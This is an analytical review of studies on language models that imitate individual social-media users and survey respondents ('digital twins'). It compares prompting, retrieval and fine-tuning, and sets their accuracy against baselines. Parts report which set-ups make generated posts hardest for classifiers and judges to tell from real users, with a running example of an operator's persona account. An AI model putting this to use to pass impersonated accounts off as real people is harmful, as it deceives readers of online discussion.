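Pagan and colleagues ran their five set-ups on nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, was included to test whether size helps. Each model wrote one-sentence replies as 250 users of X, 492 members of Reddit's politics forum and 59 "users" of Bluesky. The researchers compared these with 20 real replies from each user. Each Bluesky "user" is a cluster of similar accounts with a made-up identifier, so that part of the experiment tests community personas.

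When models were given only a persona description, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's past replies, the classifier's accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform. The description made almost no difference compared with a bare request for a reply, and it made some models' text slightly easier to detect. Adding ten of the user's own replies lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding retrieved posts lowered it by about another 2 to 10. Both effects appeared in nearly every model.

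Fine-tuning had no such consistent effect. It helped the instruction-tuned models most, but made several base models noticeably easier to detect. A possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that training on real posts mainly removes an assistant-like style. Base models have little of that style to begin with and may pick up new patterns instead.

With each model's best set-up, the classifier still got roughly 70 to 80% of cases right. Llama 3.1 70B did no better than the small models. Emotional tone was the hardest difference to remove. Positive emotion still distinguished generated from real text on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion did so on Reddit. All nine models are far weaker than today's best, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Fine-tuning was always the last step added, so the experiment did not test it alone.

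### Sounding human and meaning the same thing

The set-ups that were hardest to detect also produced replies less similar to what the users had written. Median cosine similarity to the real reply fell from 0.34 to about 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

In a further test, each model wrote 20 replies to every message, and software picked the one closest in meaning to the real reply. This raised the median similarity on X from 0.19 to 0.32. This method couldn't be used to run an account because it requires the real reply, but it shows that the models could come closer than they usually did. When the software instead picked the reply that looked most human, the median was 0.17. The two methods picked the same reply only 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Pagan and colleagues conclude that human-likeness and accuracy of meaning are competing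 goals for current models.

Some of this conflict may come from the arithmetic of the score. Asked about the fare rise, the driver might swear at the council, reminisce about 1994 or post a single emoji. Scale the embedding of every plausible reply to length 1, average them all, and call the length of the average m. If the replies all mean the same thing, m is 1, and the more they vary, the smaller it gets. The driver's actual reply u is one draw from this set. A perfect imitation of the driver would be another independent draw, v, and the expected similarity between the two is

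E[u · v] = E[u] · E[v] = m²

Suppose a model always gives the most middling answer, such as "Fares are too high", whose embedding points in the direction of the average. That answer's expected similarity to the real reply is m, which is higher than the perfect imitation's m² because m is below 1. With m = 0.5, the bland answer scores 0.5 and the perfect imitation scores 0.25.

A fall in similarity therefore doesn't prove that a model has become worse at imitating somebody, because it may just be giving less cautious answers. Pagan and colleagues didn't measure how similar two answers by the same person to the same message usually are, which one would need to know to tell the difference. Their trade-off is a real pattern in the scores, but it's weaker evidence about whether a model can sound like a person and express that person's opinions at the same time.

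### Training on thousands of users

Schwager and colleagues tested fine-tuning with and without information about the user. They used English and German replies on X, largely from political discussion, and readers' comments on the news site of RTL, Luxembourg's main broadcaster. In each language they trained three 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral, on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others. For each test user, a model received between 3 and 29 earlier exchanges, a biography based on those exchanges, both, or neither. It then had to write the user's latest reply.

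The results for Llama 3.1 in English are shown below as the score before fine-tuning → the score after. Higher BLEU and ROUGE-1 scores and lower distances are better.

| Information about the user | BLEU | Length ratio | ROUGE-1 | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 → 0.076 | 4.42 → 1.00 | 0.079 → 0.207 | 0.615 → 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.005 → 0.079 | 4.91 → 0.94 | 0.084 → 0.220 | 0.513 → 0.407 |
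| Past replies | 0.054 → 0.077 | 1.12 → 1.09 | 0.182 → 0.229 | 0.428 → 0.399 |
| Both | 0.053 → 0.083 | 1.11 → 0.96 | 0.190 → 0.229 | 0.420 → 0.397 |

Before fine-tuning, the model did much better with a user's past replies than with a biography, so Schwager and colleagues recommend real posts over descriptions. But most of that advantage seems to have come from showing the model the format of a reply on X. With only a biography, it wrote replies nearly five times too long, and about five past replies were enough to bring them to a sensible length. Once fine-tuning had taught every version the format, the gap in distance between the biography and past-reply versions shrank from 0.085 to 0.008.

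A longer history still helped the fine-tuned model, whose word-overlap scores kept rising as the history grew towards 29 exchanges, with no clear plateau. Model size mattered less than one might expect. A fine-tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters reached a distance of 0.420, about the same as an unmodified Qwen3 with 8 billion, at 0.418.

In German, fine-tuning brought the wording closer to that of the real replies but barely changed how close the meaning was. Llama 3.1's BLEU score rose from 0.065 to 0.095, while its embedding distance only fell from 0.509 to 0.504. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning improved length and wording but moved the meaning further from the real replies. Ministral's replies went from 2.98 times as long as the real ones to 1.08 times, and its ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.081 to 0.114, but its embedding distance also rose, from 0.583 to 0.597. The distance increased more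 for the other two models, going from 0.578 to 0.610 for Qwen3. It also increased when measured with an embedding model designed for Luxembourgish.

Schwager and colleagues suggest that the models knew too little Luxembourgish before training, so they learned the form of a comment but not its content. Training on all three languages together didn't help. The difference in sources complicates the comparison, because the Luxembourgish texts are comments on news articles on a moderated site, while the others are replies to posts on X. The averaging effect could also contribute, since a long, on-topic answer from an untrained model is a fairly safe guess at what a reader might say. Someone who checked only length and wording would have thought the training had worked.

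### The genre of replies and the person

In the English table, a fine-tuned model given no information about the user did as well as one without fine-tuning that was prompted with the user's biography and up to 29 of their replies. The distances were 0.418 and 0.420.

The distance fell by 0.218, from 0.615 for the worst version to 0.397 for the best. Training without user information accounts for 0.197 of that, or 90%, so most of the improvement in this score comes from learning how people reply on X in general. In one printed example, somebody posts that their father has just died. The real user replies "I'm so sorry for your loss" with the poster's name, and the fine-tuned model writes "So sorry for your loss". The distance is a low 0.16, though nearly anybody would have written the same.

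Since none of the test users was in the training data, training could teach the models only the genre. Adding the person's biography and history to the trained model lowered the distance by another 0.021. This reduction is small but well above the variation between repeated runs. It may also be a large part of the possible improvement, since nobody knows how much of a person's next reply is predictable.

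One way to isolate what is personal in a user's history is to give the model somebody else's history and see how much worse it does. Schwager and colleagues suspect that even a stranger's replies would make an untrained model's format more consistent, but they did not test this. Sui and colleagues made a similar swap on two classification tasks, tagging movies and categorising news. They calculated which change to the model's internal state would have improved its predictions of a person's past answers, and found that the same change helped with that person's new questions. Changes calculated from other people's records helped less, even when the other person had used the same labels. This is good evidence that histories contain something individual, though tagging a movie is a much narrower task than writing a post.

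Sui and colleagues also tested whether the patterns shared between personal adapters reflect real people. They compared directions of change learned from genuine users with directions learned from randomly grouped records. Both captured a good deal of the changes in other users' adapters, but the directions from genuine users captured 14 to 21 percentage points more. A fair amount of what a "personal" adapter learns would therefore also be learned from randomly grouped records.

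Studies that use authorship measures test more directly whether generated text resembles one writer's work. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples from each of more than 400 real authors and evaluated the output with several measures, including software that predicts who wrote a text. The models came fairly close to people's styles in news and email but struggled with blogs and forums, where writing is informal and people differ in small ways that are hard to describe. Social-media posts are more like forum posts than news articles.

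*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports worse results for imitations of 50 bloggers. Qwen3 32B wrote posts with no style information, with five samples of the blogger's writing, with a style profile, or with samples plus contrasting posts by others. On a measure of authorship, all four versions matched the target blogger less closely than another human blogger's posts did. The measure may partly reflect traits of machine writing in general, which would make it another test of whether text can be detected as AI-written.

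That study also found that baseline scores were 28 percentage points higher when the model was given the real post's first sentence to indicate the topic instead of a neutral summary. The first sentence inflated the scores because it contains the author's style as well as the topic.

### Training on communities

Ghaffari and colleagues compared their community adapters with two baselines: IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 without an adapter, and the same model with a single adapter trained on all the communities together, without distinguishing between them. These baselines help separate what an adapter learns about the genre from what it learns about a particular community.

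| Version | Overall resemblance to real comments (MAUVE) | Similarity to the actual reply (BERTScore) | Variety of wording | Community identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.025 | 0.829 | 0.734 | not applicable |
| One adapter for everybody | 0.239 | 0.787 | 0.329 | not applicable |
| Users sorted by forum | 0.079 | 0.792 | 0.296 | 0.262 |
| Users sorted by what they wrote | 0.205 | 0.803 | 0.346 | 0.132 |

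MAUVE compares the full set of generated comments with the full set of real ones. BERTScore compares each generated reply with the real one by matching words of similar meaning. The variety column gives the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

The trade-off seen on X, Reddit and Bluesky also appears here. Every adapter made the comments as a whole look more like Reddit comments but moved individual replies further from what people had actually answered. The untrained model's wording was also more than twice as varied.

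The single adapter for everybody scored highest for overall resemblance to what real users wrote, ahead of all five that distinguished between communities. Ghaffari and colleagues calculated its score from only 200 comments, compared with 2,000 for each of the others, so its lead is uncertain. The result is consistent with the English results from X, where learning the genre accounted for most of the improvement.

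The classifier guesses the community from vocabulary, so a model could make a cycling forum identifiable just by mentioning bicycles in every comment. Consistent with this, communities were easier to identify when the method of grouping users followed forum boundaries more closely. The score is weak evidence of whether the model reproduced a community's manner or opinions.

In *BluePrint*, Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues (2025) collected posts, likes and follows by 236,331 Bluesky users around the 2025 Canadian election, grouped the users into 25 clusters, and trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 on this data. Human judges saw a real post next to a generated one and tried to pick the real one. They were right 71.9% of the time when the generated post came from the best unmodified model, but only 56.0% when it came from the best fine-tuned one, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

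The models also had to predict what users would do next, such as liking a post, following its author or ignoring it. Fine-tuning had taught the model how people in a cluster write, but it improved these predictions only slightly. The better adapter scored 0.355 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.331 for the same model without fine-tuning and 0.344 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, used the same data to train 25 adapters, one per cluster, for each of four models, and ran 595 simulated social networks. They then trained a classifier to tell simulated threads from real ones. It was 99.99% accurate for unmodified Qwen 2.5, which had a short prompt and a persona description, and 95.3% accurate for the fine-tuned version. They ran only Qwen both ways, so how much fine-tuning helped the other three models is unknown.

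Human judges scored close to guessing and a classifier reached 95% because they had different tasks. The judges compared single posts, while the classifier was trained on 200,000 examples and had access to whole threads, where small habits add up. Whether a persona is "indistinguishable" from real users therefore depends on who or what is judging and how much text is available to them.

In the simulations, all the unmodified Qwen agents started with the same opinion on two of the three survey questions, although each had a different persona description. The agents with cluster adapters disagreed from the start and changed their opinions nearly four times as often. That looks more like a real network, but Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues had no human figures to compare it with, so more disagreement isn't necessarily more accurate.

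Adding information to the context could make generated posts easier to tell from real ones. When agents could see their own survey answers, the classifier's average accuracy rose from 94.3% to 98.4%, because the agents kept steering every thread towards the survey topic. Similarly, if the bus driver's prompt mentions the daughter in Leeds, the account might bring her up in every post.

### One adapter per person

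The training described so far used many people's posts. In the earliest direct comparison with retrieval, *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) instead trained a separate adapter for each person, using only that person's data. They trained 37,560 adapters for FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, and tested them on LaMP, a set of seven personalisation tasks. For retrieval, they gave the unmodified model four of the user's own records.

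Averaged over the seven tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. These figures are a large part of why retrieval is seen as the better way to personalise a model. But the results varied a lot between tasks. Here are the best ROUGE-1 scores from the four writing tasks.

| Task | No personalisation | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
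|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| News headlines | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Titles of academic papers | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

On tweet paraphrasing, the task closest to social-media personas, adapters brought no improvement and retrieval brought less than 3%. Much more of the average gain came from writing email subject lines and from choosing which of two papers a researcher would cite. Paraphrasing is also an easy test of a persona, since the model already has the tweet's content and most of the words it needs.

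The adapters had little training data, since the average user in the tweet task had only about 16 tweets on file. The model was also trained to complete tweets but tested on paraphrasing them. Salemi and Zamani found that adapters tended to help more when a user had more records in five of the seven tasks, while retrieval tended to help less, perhaps because the right record is harder to find in a large store. The gap between the two methods might therefore narrow or reverse for somebody with thousands of posts, although this evidence is only a correlation between users. One of the exceptions occurred because researchers with long publication lists often hadn't written the papers in their own records, so training on those papers taught the model somebody else's style.

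Later tests on newer models don't reproduce the large gap. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with private adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, using six of the LaMP tasks but not the tweets. In movie tagging, a model trained on everybody's data, with no personalisation, was right 59.5% of the time. Retrieval reached 59.8% at best, and private adapters reached 67.9%. Combining the two lowered accuracy to 54.2%. For news headlines, the unpersonalised model, retrieval and private adapters all scored 0.202.

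The change probably occurred because FLAN-T5 never had pooled training on these tasks. Salemi and Zamani ruled that out to protect privacy, so the four retrieved records had to show the model both what a good answer looked like and what this user preferred. The English results from X show how much it can help to show a model what a good answer looks like. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, pooled training had already taught the model the task before the private adapters were added.

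Cao and colleagues also propose their own method, which uses neither retrieved text nor private adapters. It learns a short list of numbers for each user and adds a summary of the user's past records that gives more weight to recent ones. It reached 75.1% in movie tagging and had the best or joint best score in all six tasks. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so the comparison between the older methods is probably more neutral than the results for the new one.

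### Why the results on fine-tuning differ

The order in which researchers add biographies, past replies and fine-tuning explains much of the disagreement, and the English table from Schwager and colleagues shows this within a single experiment. Fine-tuning reduced Llama 3.1's embedding distance by 0.197 when the model knew nothing about the user, by 0.106 when it had a biography, by 0.029 when it had past replies, and by 0.023 when it had both. The past replies had already shown the model how people write on X, so it had less to learn from fine-tuning. Pagan and colleagues tested fine-tuning only when the model already had both, the condition in which Schwager and colleagues found that it helped least.

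The two experiments also started from different models. Schwager and colleagues trained only instruction-tuned models, and Pagan and colleagues also found that such models improved with training. In their experiment, the cases where training made text easier to detect were mostly base models, so the two sets of results are compatible on this point.

The two experiments seem to conflict over whether example posts help. In Schwager and colleagues' experiment, adding past replies to a biography brought the untrained model closer to the user's meaning in English, with distance falling from 0.513 to 0.420. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, the set-ups with examples and retrieval were further from the user's meaning than a description alone. Different instructions may explain this. Pagan and colleagues asked for a single sentence, so their models already had the length roughly right. Schwager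 and colleagues set no such limit, and the model with only a biography wrote replies nearly five times the proper length. Adding past replies corrected the length, which would have reduced the distance whatever those replies conveyed about the person. The experiments also used different embedding models, so their similarity figures can't be compared directly.

The amount of data from each person is the main obstacle to applying these results to digital twins. One adapter learns from about 16 tweets by a single user, while a pooled model learns from up to 30 replies by each of 3,800 users, or up to 114,000 replies in total. None of these experiments trained a digital twin on several thousand posts by one prolific person, as an operator might. The correlation that Salemi and Zamani found is the best hint these experiments offer of how that would turn out.

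## Survey studies that check digital twins person by person

A real reply on X mixes an opinion with wording, mood and whatever the person had just read, so it is hard to tell which of these a digital twin got wrong. Survey researchers avoid this by asking questions with fixed answers. They gather a lot of information about a person, put it in a model's prompt, have the model answer new questions as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own. Some also ask the person the same questions again a few weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

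### Where the 85% figure comes from

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and their views on current issues. The researchers put the whole transcript, 6,491 words on average, into a language model's prompt. The model then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and backgrounds.

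The twins chose the same answer as the person they modeled 68.85% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a relative accuracy of 85%.

Most of that 85% didn't depend on the interview. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71%, and twins given a short paragraph written by the person reached 70%. The interview's content also mattered more than its wording. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the person's way of talking, relative accuracy fell only to 83%. A model can therefore learn a good deal about someone's opinions without seeing how they talk.

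Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used questionnaires instead of interviews. Over several weeks, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices, and then answered 88 of them a second time. The researchers kept those 88 out of the prompt and had the twins predict them. They gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

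If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 71.72% and the people's own second answers averaged 81.72%, so relative accuracy was 88%. Because wrong answers can earn partial credit, even random answers scored 59.17%.

Changing the method made little difference to accuracy. Toubia and colleagues tried different models, data formats, summaries and reasoning instructions, and accuracy stayed between 67.88% and 71.92%. A model they fine-tuned on 500 of the participants reached 69.61%, slightly below the best prompts.

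### The mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same twins a harder test, using 19 new studies with 164 outcomes in total. These included whether people would apply for a particular job, how they felt about hiring algorithms, and whether they would share a certain article on social media. In all, 1,784 people from *Twin-2K-500* took part. Each twin's prompt contained its human counterpart's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

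Peng and colleagues compared these twins with versions that had less information.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money to demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. It raised the correlation, which shows whether the twins put people in the right order, by more, but the result was still low at 0.197. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

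Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure without telling one person from another, by reflecting which statements most people agree with.

Peng and colleagues use a small example to show how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics both answer 3, so each is off by one point. Twins based on the full record answer 3 and 5, so each is still off by one point, but they are in the right order.

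The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached a correlation of 0.232. Replacing the record with a summary a tenth as long gave about the same results, which can lower prompt costs.

The researchers also describe five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also close to stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of a twin built from a person's full record differed from that person's by 0.252 on average, but from those of a twin given only that person's demographics by 0.132. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They consistently expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than the participants did. Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed.

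Toubia and colleagues had seen the last problem in their own data. When they asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. They also described a flu that kills 10% of patients and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

These low correlations could mean that the records contain little useful information or that the model uses them badly. To find out, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same records, along with up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so even with those extra answers, the program could not predict much from the records. The twins did about as well as the program did with 180 people's answers, which is respectable because the twins had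 none to learn from.

### Splitting an answer into four parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how twins can have both high accuracy and low correlations. They split each answer into four parts: the average answer to that question, the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, the person's particular response to that question, and noise, which is whatever would change if the person answered again.

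Suppose the bus driver is a real person and rates three statements from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely). The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Average answer | General tendency | Response to this question | Noise | Driver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus fares are too high | 70 | +5 | +20 | −3 | 92 |
| Parking charges are too high | 65 | +5 | −30 | +4 | 44 |
| Buses should run later | 60 | +5 | +10 | −5 | 70 |

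The driver agrees with things slightly more than other people do, which accounts for the +5 in every row. The driver is recognisable by the anger about fares and calm about parking shown in the next column.

Ahn and colleagues estimated the sizes of these parts from *Twin-2K-500*, where people had answered the same questions twice. After they removed each question's average, 38.8% of the remaining variation was noise, 6.4% was general tendency, and 54.8% was people's responses to particular questions (the person-by-question signal). So most of what reliably separates people is specific to the question, and a description like "grumpy but fair" covers only the 6.4%.

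The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the person-by-question signal. That signal is partly predictable, because a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it.

Results also depended heavily on the topic. The twins recovered signal amounting to 13.4% of the variation between people on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions, although stable differences between people were about as large on those. The records included each person's party and ideology, which reveal a lot about policy views but little about, for example, how someone judges a gamble. But the comparison can't show whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

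### How the average can beat a twin

Suppose we predict the driver's three answers with the average answer to each question, which gives 70, 65 and 60. The errors are 22, 21 and 10, so the accuracy is 82.3 out of 100. A twin that reflects the driver's anger about transport costs answers 90, 95 and 75. It is almost exactly right about fares and later buses but 51 points off on parking, so its accuracy is 80.7, which is lower than the accuracy of the averages even though they use no information about the driver.

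Ahn and colleagues ran this comparison on four real datasets. They calculated each average from other people's answers, so it never included the answer being predicted.

| Data | Twin's accuracy | Accuracy of giving everyone the average |
|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social-science studies | 71.36 | 73.30 |

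The average predicted people's answers more accurately than the digital twins did in every comparison. In *Twin-2K-500*, it was 92.6% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, while the twins were 89.0% as accurate. The 88% that Toubia and colleagues reported is therefore not evidence that the twins captured individual differences.

Some algebra shows why this happens so easily. Let V be the average squared error from giving everybody the average. Let r be the correlation between twins and people on a question, and k the spread of the twins' answers divided by the spread of the people's. Even if the twins have every question's average exactly right, their squared error is

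V × (1 + k² − 2rk)

which is smaller than V only when k is less than 2r. In the mega-study, r was about 0.24 once Ahn and colleagues had subtracted the question averages from both sets of answers, and k was typically 0.63. The twins' answers would have needed a spread below 0.48 to beat the average. They departed from it too boldly for how often they were right about the direction. The studies scored absolute errors instead of squared ones, so the threshold is approximate.

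The formula also shows that two of the complaints about twins conflict. Peng and colleagues want twins to vary as much as people do, but more variation makes individual predictions less accurate unless the correlation also improves.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the twins, since the average needs other people's answers to the question and a twin doesn't. Nobody could use the average to predict how the driver will react to a timetable announced this morning. Still, the comparison shows how little an accuracy score proves without such a baseline. Ahn and colleagues found 52 papers that had applied predictions from simulated people. Only six had compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six had included this baseline.

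### Giving the predictions to the wrong person

A twin could predict a person's answers less accurately than the human average does and still capture something about that person. To check for this, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's human average from both the twins' and the people's answers, correlated the remainders and squared the result. A perfect match gives 100%, and twins that don't reflect differences between people give about 0%. The mega-study twins scored 4.44%.

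The researchers then reassigned the predictions for each participant to another participant in the same study and recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times, and the score never rose above 0.036%. Reassignment keeps the averages and the spread of the predictions the same and removes only the link to the right person, so the twins had captured something real about individuals, even if it was small.

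About half of the 4.44% came from demographics, since twins with only the 14 demographic facts scored 2.19%. A simple regression that used the full records and other people's answers to the question scored 9.00%, so the records contained more information than the twins used.

### Fine-tuning made answers more varied but less personal

Two of these projects also fine-tuned twins. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to the *Twin-2K-500* questions and tested it on the new questions in the mega-study. Training made the twins' answers less alike. The spread of their answers to a question was typically 63% of the human spread before training and 93% after.

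But Ahn and colleagues found that the fine-tuned twins recovered less of the person-by-question signal. The amount recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variation between people, out of an estimated 47.8 points available. In *Twin-2K-500*, where Toubia and colleagues had trained a smaller model on 500 people, it fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points out of 54.8. Training had made the mega-study twins differ from one another about as much as people do, but most of those differences did not match the differences between the people they represented.

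The fine-tuned twins were also worse at matching group averages. In the mega-study, the correlation between the twins' and the people's average answers to each question fell from 0.77 to 0.59. In *Twin-2K-500* it fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

Training on far more data had a similar limit. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they named Socrates, on 2.9 million answers collected from more than 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. They report that its predicted answer distributions matched the human ones 13% better than GPT-4o's did.

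Ahn and colleagues scored two versions of Socrates person by person, using the same measure as in the reassignment test. They separated the 170 studies used in training from the 40 held out.

| Model | Training studies | Held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised fine-tuning | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference optimisation | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned on either | 1.50% | 1.77% |

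Supervised fine-tuning looks five times as good as an ordinary model on studies from its training data, but less than half as good on new studies. An operator who tested a fine-tuned twin on subjects covered by its training posts could overestimate it in the same way. Socrates wasn't trained from GPT-4o-mini, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training, but the drop between the two columns doesn't depend on the comparison with GPT-4o-mini.

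*Synthetic Personalities* describes Centaur, another model of this kind, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Peng and colleagues tried basing their twins on Centaur, but it did worse than GPT-4.1.

One result favors fine-tuning. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3.5-27B on participants' survey answers and interviews. It matched people's answers on the General Social Survey 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 with the same kind of information in its prompt. The fine-tuned model's answers were also less distorted as a group. An adapter trained on demographics and answers, without the interviews and surveys, removed much less of the distortion.

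The outcome probably differed because this training covered the kinds of questions on the test. The model could learn from other people how answers to those questions depend on the rest of a person's record, which is the same advantage the regression had. The twins that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned had to answer questions unlike those in their training data, which is closer to what an account faces when the news changes. The new adapter also failed in games where participants divided real money, giving nearly everybody the same answer.

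All these fine-tuned models learned from many people at once, so they say little about a private adapter for the driver.

### The case for twins

Park and colleagues' revision is also the best evidence that prompted twins can capture individuals. They removed 27 survey questions that resembled something in the interview and reran everything with Claude Opus 5.5. This time they reported the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone.

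| Method | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Twins with demographics were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The interview closed half of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with their own answers, and adding survey answers closed two-thirds of it. The twins with the most information agreed with their own person 73% of the time, and with a version of the model that had no information about anyone 64% of the time. Twins with demographics agreed less with their own person (61%) than with that version of the model (75%).

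This is a much better result than the mega-study's, probably in part because of the questions. The General Social Survey covers attitudes and circumstances that come up in a life story. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. The twins with survey answers also had the person's replies to other questions from the same survey, some on closely related subjects. In the money games, none of the prompted twins predicted choices clearly better than using the average for everyone did.

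Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards.

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) found that a few relevant examples can help a lot. It used data from 301 young smokers, each of whom had rated ten messages about quitting. Models that saw seven of a person's ratings predicted the exact rating for the other three messages 45 to 49% of the time, depending on what the person was rating. Without those ratings, the models managed 39% at most. But seven ratings are enough to reveal whether someone rates everything highly, and no baseline repeated each person's usual rating. The gain may therefore come more from that general tendency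 than from responses to particular messages.

Many uses of digital twins don't require accuracy about each individual. For example, a council that wants to know roughly how many residents will object to a fare rise only needs the twins to be right on average. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) recommends twins most for estimating how a group's answers are distributed, especially when there are few answer options and people mostly agree, and least for predicting individuals' answers. It also found that more sophisticated retrieval brought only limited gains, and suggests that the spread of possible answers limits reliability more than the retrieval method does.

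The twins' group averages are also unreliable. In the mega-study, their average differed from the people's by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that this makes the twins' average about as precise as a survey of ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they share the same model and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center publication, Smith (2026) reports that twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith adds that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. An operator who tested a post on a thousand twins before publishing it could get a forecast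 that looked certain but was badly wrong.

### From survey answers to posts

All these twins drew on interviews and questionnaires, but the operator of an account is more likely to have posts. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested whether posts are enough for a model to answer a survey as the person who wrote them. They had four models fill in a 60-question personality test as each of 125 people, using that person's Facebook posts, which averaged 867 words per person. The test measures the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

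Giving the models each person's posts helped in some cases and not in others. For openness, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error fell from 0.58 without the posts to 0.50 with them. But two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, had errors of 0.47 without the posts. The real scores had a standard deviation of 0.62, so if they were roughly normally distributed, guessing the group's average for everyone would have produced an error of about 0.8 × 0.62, or 0.49, which is about the same as GPT-4's error with the posts.

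Its errors also varied widely, averaging 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest, so it had mostly described everybody as fairly open. More text didn't reliably help. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 increasingly long portions of the six longest texts, its errors rose about as often as they fell.

In another test, the researchers gave the models a person's trait scores and asked for matching answers. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism, so inferring traits from the posts was only part of the difficulty. The models are old and the sample is small, so current systems may do better. But a personality test is probably also a poor use of Facebook posts, because 867 words about football and family may not reveal how tidy someone is.

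Posts could be easier or harder to predict than survey answers, because a survey asks everybody the same questions, while people choose what to post about and tend to return to the same few subjects. An old post about fares is more like an earlier answer to the same question, which recovered 58% of the person-by-question signal, than like a personality score. This is a reason to expect a twin with plenty of old posts to do better on the driver's favourite subjects than the survey twins did on new questions, though none of these studies tested this.

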